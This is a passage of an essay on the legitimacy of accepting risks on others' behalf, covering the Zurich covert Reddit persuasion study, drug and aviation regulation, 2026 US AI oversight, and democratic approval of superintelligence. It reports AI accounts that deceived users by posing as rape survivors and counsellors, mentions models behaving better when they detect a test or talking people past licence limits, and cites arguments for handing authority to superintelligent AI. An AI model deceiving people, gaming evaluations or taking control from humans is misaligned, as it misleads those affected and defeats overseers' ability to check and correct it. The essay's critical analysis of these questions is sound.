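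### Aftermath

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but replied that blocking publication was outside its remit. It added that the project yielded important insights, that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

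On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and within days the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit's software had already hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within their first two weeks, though the researchers said no user had raised the possibility of AI. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit later refined its detection tools.

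The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before experiments, and its guidance now covers both subjects. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), a list of tips for applicants, allows deception only if the expected benefit outweighs it and no honest method would work. Researchers must tell participants about the deception afterwards, online as well as in person. The university's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), a self-assessment form, includes a question on whether a study might conflict with an online platform's norms. Researchers may depart from those norms if they justify doing so.

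After a "yes" on the checklist, an application is still only "recommended". The rule on changes to a study is also weak. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guide for applicants, lets a group application covering several studies leave details open. A later change needs a new application only if it turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes", and the researchers check this themselves. A team that had already ticked "yes" for deception and for unaware participants could perhaps add personal profiles without a new review.

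### Whether the committee was weak, wrong or unable to license the experiment

The facts best support the view that the committee lacked power. It identified the main problems a year before the scandal, but the researchers went ahead without informing participants or following the platform's rules. The committee could not legally stop them, and apparently nobody checked what they did with its advice. It still had some influence, because journals often require ethics approval. If it had plainly refused, the study would have been hard to publish, and the researchers could not have defended calling it "approved".

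The best evidence that the committee also judged badly is that it didn't reject the study. It gave advice that was incompatible with the design and left the researchers to resolve the conflict. The university later described the risks as minimal, which is also hard to accept when the AI posed as rape survivors and trauma counsellors. But the committee may not have known about those identities or the personal profiles when it gave its advice, so its original mistake may have been not asking enough questions.

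The case leaves open whether a committee could ever license covert research on persuasion. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, and Hurst's conditions can also permit it. A committee might reasonably approve a version in which the moderators agreed, the AI told no lies about its life and the researchers let people withdraw their data afterwards. The committee would still be overriding any claim the forum's members had against taking part.

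It is much harder to see how a committee could have licensed the experiment as the researchers ran it. They didn't need the invented traumas to test the AI's arguments, and the forum had a published rule against what they were doing. Even a binding committee vote in favour wouldn't have given them a stronger reason to deceive the forum's members.

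## Regulators that accept risks on the public's behalf

A regulator, such as a drug agency or a nuclear safety commission, applies general standards to products and plants that may affect millions of people, and nobody asks those people individually for consent. An ethics committee usually reviews one study at a time, and the researchers could often have asked the participants. The legislature gives the regulator its powers by statute, setting its purpose and leaving it to work out the details. Unlike the committee in Zurich, the regulator can usually enforce its decisions.

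The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals are an example of a general standard. Under them, an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in any other accident. Other accidents kill roughly 5 Americans in 10,000 each year, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets this limit, but the choice of 0.1 per cent is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The Commission sets the same limit for neighbours who want no nuclear risk and those who would accept ten times the limit, which is the kind of centralized decision that worried MacLean.

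### From application to withdrawal

The painkiller Vioxx went through every stage of regulatory approval. In November 1998 its maker, Merck, asked the FDA for permission to sell it for arthritis and other pain. American law requires a company to show in well-controlled trials that its drug works, and the FDA judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients. Merck ran the trials and submitted the results, which showed no visible excess of heart attacks among the roughly 5,000 patients who had taken the drug. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The conditions of approval included a label that set out the permitted uses, doses and warnings, and a duty to report serious side effects.

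The first clear warning came from a later Merck trial of about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4 per cent of patients on Vioxx, against 0.1 per cent of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, and the trial couldn't test this because nobody in it took a placebo. The FDA consulted outside advisers in February 2001, but it had to negotiate the wording of a new warning with Merck, and the label didn't change until April 2002. In September 2004 a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx as among those on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug. By then some 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to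 order safety studies and label changes after approval.

The FDA's approval was therefore a provisional judgement, and the first patients to take Vioxx supplied some of the evidence that later overturned it. Still, each patient had a prescribing doctor and a chance to refuse the drug. The approval made it legal to sell Vioxx, but not to give it to an unwilling patient. A nuclear plant's neighbours get no such chance to refuse. If the plant's licence makes it permissible to expose them to the risk, it does so without their consent, so the regulator needs some other basis for its authority.

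### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered one of the best-known accounts of that basis. He called it the service conception, because an authority earns its position by serving the people under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out its three parts:

1. **The dependence thesis:** the case for an authority depends on reasons that already apply to the people under it. A drug company already has reason not to poison its customers, whatever the FDA does.
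2. **The normal justification thesis:** an authority is normally legitimate if people are likely to comply better with those reasons by following its directives than by acting on their own judgement.
3. **The pre-emption thesis:** a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's own reasons and isn't weighed alongside them. A pharmacist who considers selling a banned drug shouldn't add the ban to her own estimate of the danger, because the ban already reflects the danger and she would count it twice.

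Raz later added an independence condition, which requires that getting the right answer on a matter be more important than people deciding it for themselves. An agency might choose people's spouses better than they do and still have no authority over marriage. The condition seems easy to meet for the strength of a reactor's walls, but harder to meet for whether a patient should accept a higher risk of bleeding to lower her chance of a stroke.

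Authority of this kind varies from person to person. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on drug safety, because she would do no better by following it. This is a problem for a regulator, which has to issue the same rules for everyone. Part of the answer is that many rules solve coordination problems. Smoke from one factory may be harmless while the combined smoke from hundreds is deadly, and even an engineer who fully understands this can't work out her factory's fair share alone. A shared limit also avoids the stalemate in Hansson's town.

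Raz's service conception works best for the company that applies for a licence. Merck had a financial interest in believing that naproxen explained the heart attacks, so it would probably have met its duty to patients better by deferring to a well-informed regulator. The theory explains less about the neighbours of a nuclear plant, because the commission doesn't order them to do anything, except perhaps not to obstruct the plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes having the power to impose duties on people from merely being justified in coercing them, and exposing people to a risk they never accepted looks more like coercion. Even if Raz's conditions give the commission authority over the plant's operator, the risk to the neighbours needs its own justification, such as the value of the electricity and a fair distribution of the danger.

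### Expertise and the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives those people authority over the rest. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the step directly from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

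The encyclopedia's entry on authority draws a related distinction between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority is an expert whose judgement gives other people reasons to believe something, though they are normally free to ignore the advice. A practical authority gives people reasons to act and can impose duties on them. A cardiologist who knows more than anyone else about Vioxx is a theoretical authority, but her knowledge doesn't entitle her to remove the drug from pharmacies.

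Raz avoids the simplest form of the fallacy because he asks whether people do better by obeying, and an expert who gives erratic orders, or whom nobody else follows, may fail that test. But if an expert passes it and the independence condition holds, Raz's theory gives her authority even if nobody appointed her. Estlund thinks this isn't enough, because people could still reasonably object to being ruled by her. If an AI system understood drug safety better than any agency, it might acquire authority over drug companies on Raz's account just by being reliable, whereas Estlund's would allow it only to advise until a legitimate process gave it that authority.

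Estlund's objection is especially strong when experts agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. In February 2005, an FDA advisory panel reviewed the evidence on Vioxx, which had been withdrawn, and voted 17 to 15 that it could return to the market. Medical training helps a panel member estimate how many extra heart attacks the drug would cause, but it helps much less in deciding how many are worth accepting to relieve arthritis pain. An agency needs a right to make this second kind of decision, and in practice it cites the statute that assigned it the task.

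### How an applicant captures its regulator

Ten of the 32 members of the Vioxx panel had recently consulted for makers of drugs of this type, according to a *New York Times* analysis. Nine of those ten voted to let the drug return to the market. The other 22 members voted 14 to 8 against it, so the ten changed the result. They may have been sincere, since companies hire experts who already think well of their products.

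Capture occurs when an applicant steers the regulator that is meant to judge it. This can happen without bribes, since a regulator may depend on the applicant for data because no one else has tested the product, for staff because the people who understand the product work in the industry, and for explanations because no one else can say why the product behaves as it does.

The Boeing 737 MAX involved all three kinds of dependence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The new aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down. During development, Boeing changed the software so that a single faulty sensor could trigger it, and gave it much more control over the tail. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a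 false activation and described the result as catastrophic. American guidance was based on pilots reacting within four seconds. A congressional investigation found that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the test and didn't report it to the agency.

The FAA also accepted Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

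In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such software, required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and forbade managers to interfere with them. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, because managers could still influence their pay and their ranking for layoffs. In January 2024, a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The accident is therefore better evidence about manufacturing and inspection than about the new certification rules.

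The reform made it harder to hide things from the FAA, but it didn't give the agency enough engineers to do the work itself. This is probably the usual result when the applicant knows far more than the regulator. A system that could out-argue the agency's staff would widen the gap between applicant and regulator.

### American review of AI models in 2026

When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, no federal law required approval to release an AI model. The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It also directed officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the order does not define (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump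 Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

The order also says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", but says the order still lays the groundwork for one.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The directive targeted foreign use, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), but Anthropic had to withdraw the models from all public use. They returned on 1 July.

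On 26 June, while those models were still withdrawn, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and in early August officials reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But a company has good reason to treat a request as an order after seeing a rival lose its main product for almost three weeks.

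This arrangement compares badly with the FDA's, whose standard Congress wrote into law and whose advisers split over Vioxx in public. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the AI order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted partner and refuses the Democratic National Committee. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, which is fair because an agency can make a good decision without a proper mandate. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, writing from the libertarian side, shares the worry about politically unfavoured companies.

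The order is also weak on Raz's terms, because his argument depends on the authority being better informed than the people it directs. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that agencies with much of the government's cyber policy and technical expertise are only consulted, while the White House chief of staff helps decide which models count as covered. The framework might protect the public well, but outsiders can't tell without reading it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the threshold of computing power or capability above which the government reviews a model.

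*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also agreed in early December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had urged the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, and to let the government set the safety standards.

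### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would write the review of AI models into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed as of early December 2026.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
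|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed before every release | Yes | No | No, but the government may block a release |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | Release depends on approval | None | Yes, and models must meet them |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug licensing, because a company would have to wait for approval. When an agency only has the power to block a model, the model goes ahead unless the agency acts in time, so a slow or understaffed agency lets models through. If approval is required, the same agency holds models up instead. This gives the company a strong incentive to help the agency finish its review, including by supplying the data and explanations that make regulatory capture possible.

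MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on outside verifiers, who could come to depend on the industry much as Boeing's delegates depended on Boeing. To guard against this, the July version of FRONTIER would have a Commerce official license and oversee the verifiers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by using government evaluators, but the government would have to recruit people who understand the models, many of whom work for the companies.

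Companies can also influence the rules before a regulator exists. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and argues that the bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Lawmakers can read and reject such a draft, so this kind of lobbying isn't capture in itself, but it comes closer to capture if they have only the company to explain what the clauses would do.

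Even a well-drafted statute might face a constitutional challenge, because courts may decide that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are a form of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case courts do.

### What approval of a release permits

If the MONITOR Act passes and the regulator approves the system that treats the woman with the irregular heartbeat, the developer may release the system. But neither that approval nor the FDA's approval of the blood thinner waives her claim against being given the drug. Both approvals remove legal obstacles for a seller, and treating her still requires her consent. Likewise, a regulator's approval of the model that proposed spreading mosquitoes through a malarial region doesn't authorize their release.

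American courts have let a regulator's approval protect companies from injury claims for some products but not for others. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the device barred his claims under state law, which treats approval almost as a waiver on the patient's behalf. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court upheld damages for a musician who lost an arm after being injected with a drug, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The SAFE AI Act is closer to *Wyeth*, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems the better rule for AI, since the victim of a model that breaks into a hospital's computers may never have used the model or heard of the regulator.

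Approving a release also differs from approving a drug because a model keeps making new decisions after approval, while a tablet has the same ingredients in every patient. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes frontier systems as probabilistic, goal-directed and increasingly autonomous. Reviewers can therefore test only a sample of what a model might do. If they run 10,000 independent tasks and see no serious harm, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that carries out 100 million tasks a day could stay below that rate and still cause almost 30,000 serious harms daily. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. The regulator's evaluation must also remain independent of the systems it is judging.

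Monitoring after release therefore matters at least as much as the first decision. Under an earlier draft of FRONTIER, described in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, verifiers would watch for risks continuously and report at least twice a year. To withdraw a model, a regulator needs the technical means as well as the legal power. A bill described in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. This could work for a model that runs on its developer's computers. If the developer has published the weights, other people have copies,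 and the regulator can't recall those copies as Merck recalled its tablets.

A release licence could also list the kinds of action that need a separate decision, such as prescribing without a doctor or releasing an organism into the wild. The regulator would have to write the list before knowing everything the model can do, and a persuasive model might convince people that its next action isn't on the list.

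## Democratic approval and the people who disagree or have no vote

A regulator's right to accept risks for other people comes from a statute passed by an elected legislature. Voters can also decide a matter directly, by referendum. If 60 per cent of a country's voters approved the release of the genetically altered mosquitoes, the other 40 per cent would still object, and the mosquitoes would also reach people across the border who had no vote.

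### Why losing a vote is not consenting

A woman who voted against the release did not consent to it by voting, because the result would have applied to her even if she had stayed at home. The philosopher John Locke thought such a voter had consented earlier, by joining the political community. He wrote that each member takes on an obligation "to submit to the determination of the majority" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and argued that the founding agreement would otherwise mean nothing.

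This is much like broad consent to a biobank, where one general agreement at the start is followed by many particular decisions. It also has the same weakness, because most citizens never gave that general agreement. Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, concluded in 1970 that no state is legitimate, since an autonomous person can't have a duty to do something just because the state says so. A. John Simmons drew the milder conclusion that a state can be justified, because having it is better than having none, and still lack the right to command a citizen who never agreed to it. On his view, a referendum might be the best way to decide about the mosquitoes and still not give the objector any duty to accept the result.

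Most democratic theorists think the vote can bind her anyway. They need a reason other than her agreement, and they disagree about what that reason is.

### What might bind the losers

Thomas Christiano bases the majority's authority on equal standing. People who live together share institutions that shape all their lives, and they disagree about how those institutions should work. Everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience, so a group that imposes its view treats its members' judgement as worth more than other people's. An equal vote settles the disagreement in a way that everyone can see treats them as equals. If the objector sabotages the release, she puts her own judgement above her neighbours'. The same reasoning limits the majority, which would lose its authority if it took away a minority's votes or basic liberties. Its authority is also weaker over a group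 that loses every time.

In Christiano's account, citizens choose society's aims and officials and experts work out the means, so he doesn't expect voters to understand mosquito genetics. Voters have to know what they want and how much of one thing they would give up for another, and they need some way to notice when officials pursue different aims. They also have to form these aims for themselves, because an employer who can make his staff vote as he likes has more than one vote.

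Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, puts more weight on the quality of the decision. She argues that a large and varied group tends to decide better than a few clever people because its members notice different things. Her argument rests partly on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each of 101 voters has a 55 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is about 99.9 per cent. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the larger group is almost always wrong. The majority is also no more reliable than a single newspaper if all 1,001 voters copy their answer from it.

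This argument requires more of voters than Christiano's does, because they have to answer the question itself correctly more often than chance. Landemore relies on discussion among different kinds of people to make them that accurate. Even so, a majority's record of being right gives the people it outvotes more of a reason to doubt themselves than a duty to give way. Estlund asks what gives an expert the right to rule, and the same question applies to a wise crowd.

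The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Philip Pettit distinguishes a just state, which promotes freedom from domination, from a legitimate one, which imposes its laws in an appropriate way. For Pettit, legitimacy requires that citizens share equally in controlling the state. Elections aren't enough, because a majority can dominate too, so people must also be able to challenge decisions through courts, ombudsmen, the press and protest, and sometimes win. Someone who loses should be able to blame bad luck rather than a hostile power that controls her.

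On Pettit's account, most people can ignore most decisions as long as someone else monitors them. The monitors have to understand a decision well enough to find its faults, and they must be independent of the people who made it. A successful challenge must also be able to change the decision. A court could stop the mosquito release beforehand, but once the insects have spread, it could only award damages.

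### Who gets to vote

All three arguments assume that the right people are voting. Political theorists call the question of who should vote the boundary problem. Robert Dahl complained that democratic theory had neglected it, and Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic methods can't solve it. If the country and its neighbour disagree about whether the neighbour's citizens may vote on the mosquitoes, they could put that question to a vote, but they would first have to decide who may vote on it, and so on without end. Arrhenius concludes in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that using a democratic method isn't enough to make a decision democratic, because the right group also has to be using it.

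A popular answer to the question of who should have a vote is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, and that the outcome depends on who votes. He therefore argued for including everyone who might be affected by anything the voters might decide. For a powerful country, that is nearly everybody alive and many people who aren't born yet. He recognized that such an electorate is impractical, and considered limiting what a smaller one may do to outsiders or requiring it to compensate them.

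The rival all-subjected principle sounds narrower because it gives a say only to people who have to obey the decision. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on the boundary problem, notes that both principles would still push democracy towards a global electorate.

In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) criticizes the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In a well-known counterexample from Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will deeply affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The principle can meet this objection if it covers only matters that no individual has a claim to decide alone. It would then apply to decisions about the air over a town, but not to the decision about the patient's blood thinner.

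*Who Should Decide?* goes further and questions whether democracy is an ultimate value. If voting matters because it protects people, a country might make up for denying outsiders a vote by protecting them in other ways, such as a treaty that limits its actions or a court where they can sue.

If Americans voted on whether to permit an AI system that would transform economies everywhere, a bare majority could approve it. At the turnout of the 2024 presidential election, about 155 million, that majority would be under 1 per cent of the world's population. The vote would treat Americans as equals, but a Kenyan farmer would have no say. The voters would probably know little about how the system might harm her, and she couldn't vote to overturn their decision or easily challenge it in court.

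A national vote is a weaker justification for imposing risk on outsiders the less they can do to protect themselves and the longer the effects last. A defender could reply that national decisions always affect people abroad. When the American central bank raises interest rates, Kenyans may pay more to borrow, and nobody thinks they should vote on it. But Kenya's government can respond to higher rates, and the American central bank can lower them again. A national vote can settle what Americans may ask of one another, such as paying for the system or hosting it, but the developer would need some other justification for imposing the risk on the farmer.

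### A community's right to refuse

Voting can also fail to protect people in the electorate. If a dam would flood a valley of 2,000 people and supply power to ten million, the ten million can outvote the valley's residents in a national referendum. International law gives some groups in this position rights beyond a vote.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, forbids states to relocate Indigenous peoples or allow hazardous materials to be stored on their land without their free, prior and informed consent. The people must decide without pressure, before the project begins and with a fair account of what it involves. The wording is weaker for mines and dams. States must consult "in order to obtain" consent, which many governments interpret as letting them proceed without consent once they have sought it. The declaration isn't a treaty, but in *Saramaka People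 v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state must obtain consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory.

Similar language already covers a case very close to the mosquito one. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on conditions for releasing organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population. Where applicable, governments should seek or obtain the consent, or the approval and involvement, of the Indigenous and local communities that a release might affect. The word "or" leaves open whether a community can stop the release.

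This right is much narrower than the universal vetoes in Hansson's town. It belongs to particular peoples, most of whom have lost land to the states they live in, and it mainly protects the territory their way of life depends on. The right is held collectively, not by each member, so a council may accept a mine that a third of the community opposes. Those opponents are then in the same position as the losers of a referendum. Someone also has to decide who belongs to the community and who speaks for it, and a mining company may be tempted to negotiate with whichever leaders seem most likely to agree.

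A community's refusal works best against projects that stay in one place. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 14 per cent were comfortable with one nearby. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills, but the AI system can still run elsewhere and change the town's jobs and schools. If each community could veto the system itself, a single refusal would stop it everywhere. A more workable right would let a community keep the system out of its own courts, clinics and schools without stopping other people from using it.

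### Calls for public approval of superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right, and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

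The two conditions divide responsibility much as Christiano would, with scientists judging safety and the public judging whether the technology is worth having. The prohibition also puts the burden on developers, who can't proceed until the public agrees. But the statement doesn't specify which public must agree or what would count as buy-in. It might be a worldwide referendum, votes in several parliaments, or a run of good polls. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for people's belief that an authority is rightful, which is roughly what a poll measures, but people can hold that belief about an authority that has no right to rule them.

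For now the polls are unfavourable to developers. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reports a survey by the institute in which about 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable, and 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development of advanced AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the demand for buy-in, appeared with a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Campaigners published both results, and "until proven safe" is easy to agree with, but it is hard to read either poll as permission to go ahead. A U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres also quotes the condition.

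The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal made a similar demand earlier. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024) and a Harvard version, *AGI and Democracy*, they argue that public debate focuses too much on guardrails. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task. Before asking how to make AGI safe, they argue, a democracy should decide whether it wants AGI at all. They call this decision a "democratic greenlight" and point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose not to pursue.

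Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. When a company asks the public for input, it still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Landemore gives examples in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2023 Anthropic tested a model on principles from roughly 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, with contributions from some outside experts and the model itself.

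Landemore wants a global consultation in three stages. AI companies would first question hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft. She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since it would leave out many people and the models tend to flatten moral differences. She argues that most early democratic constitutions also excluded women, and later generations corrected this without starting again. That is a fair defence of a draft, but it wouldn't help if the draft led to something nobody could change later, because women won the vote under constitutions that still allowed amendment.

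Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become a world government, even if nobody had planned this. The note therefore favours a project run jointly by several democratic governments, under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. Each country's voting weight would be fixed, because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside the project would get major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty.

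The note rejects a global electorate partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. The note adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

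That is reasonable if the aim is a wide range of moral views. It does much less for the billions of people outside the coalition, who object that others are deciding for them. The note presents its conclusions as weakly held, and as reasons that other considerations might outweigh.

### Delay, rivalry and uninformed voters

Assemblies and referendums take months or years, and an AI system might need an answer within hours. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* addresses this by dividing the work. Citizens set the values and the acceptable level of risk beforehand, including limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists diagnose the problem, officials respond within those limits, and citizens later review what the officials did. This resembles the American rule for emergency trials, where a committee approves the plan before any patient arrives.

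The larger harm from delay is to people who die of diseases that a more capable system could have cured. A vote to wait imposes this serious harm on sick people who may have voted to go ahead, so the public also has to decide whether to do that.

Rivalry is harder to deal with. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If one country's voters refuse superintelligence and another country builds it, their refusal won't protect them.

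In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but will do so only if they trust the others to cooperate too. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each country should then slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Cooperation is harder with more countries. If four rivals are each independently 90 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent needed, so a country that would prefer a shared slowdown still races.

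Landemore and Tang propose to reassure each side through verification and a witness that all sides believe. That can work if the race is a stag hunt, in which each government prefers to slow down as long as the others do. But a government that would rather be the only owner of superintelligence than share a slowdown has a reason to race even when it fully trusts its rivals, so inspections won't change its mind. Rivalry also affects what approval means, because voters who approve a system only out of fear of another country's version have no decent alternative, and the lack of one can invalidate a patient's consent.

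Voters may also know too little about the subject. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so they have little reason to study it. Christiano and Bajaj (2006) report in *Democracy* that many people think most classical democratic theory asks more of citizens than they can reasonably give. Citizens' assemblies help because their members have time to learn and real influence over the result, but a few hundred informed people can't consent for everyone else.

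Nobody could learn what life with a superintelligence is like through study alone. This applies to specialists too, so it isn't a reason to leave the choice to them. It supports approving small steps that people can judge as they go, and makes a permanent decision much harder to defend.

### The November 2026 dispute

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that support for giving up some human decisions was common inside Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning is that once AI cures diseases and prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

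Mills connected this view with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Rivals had argued for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

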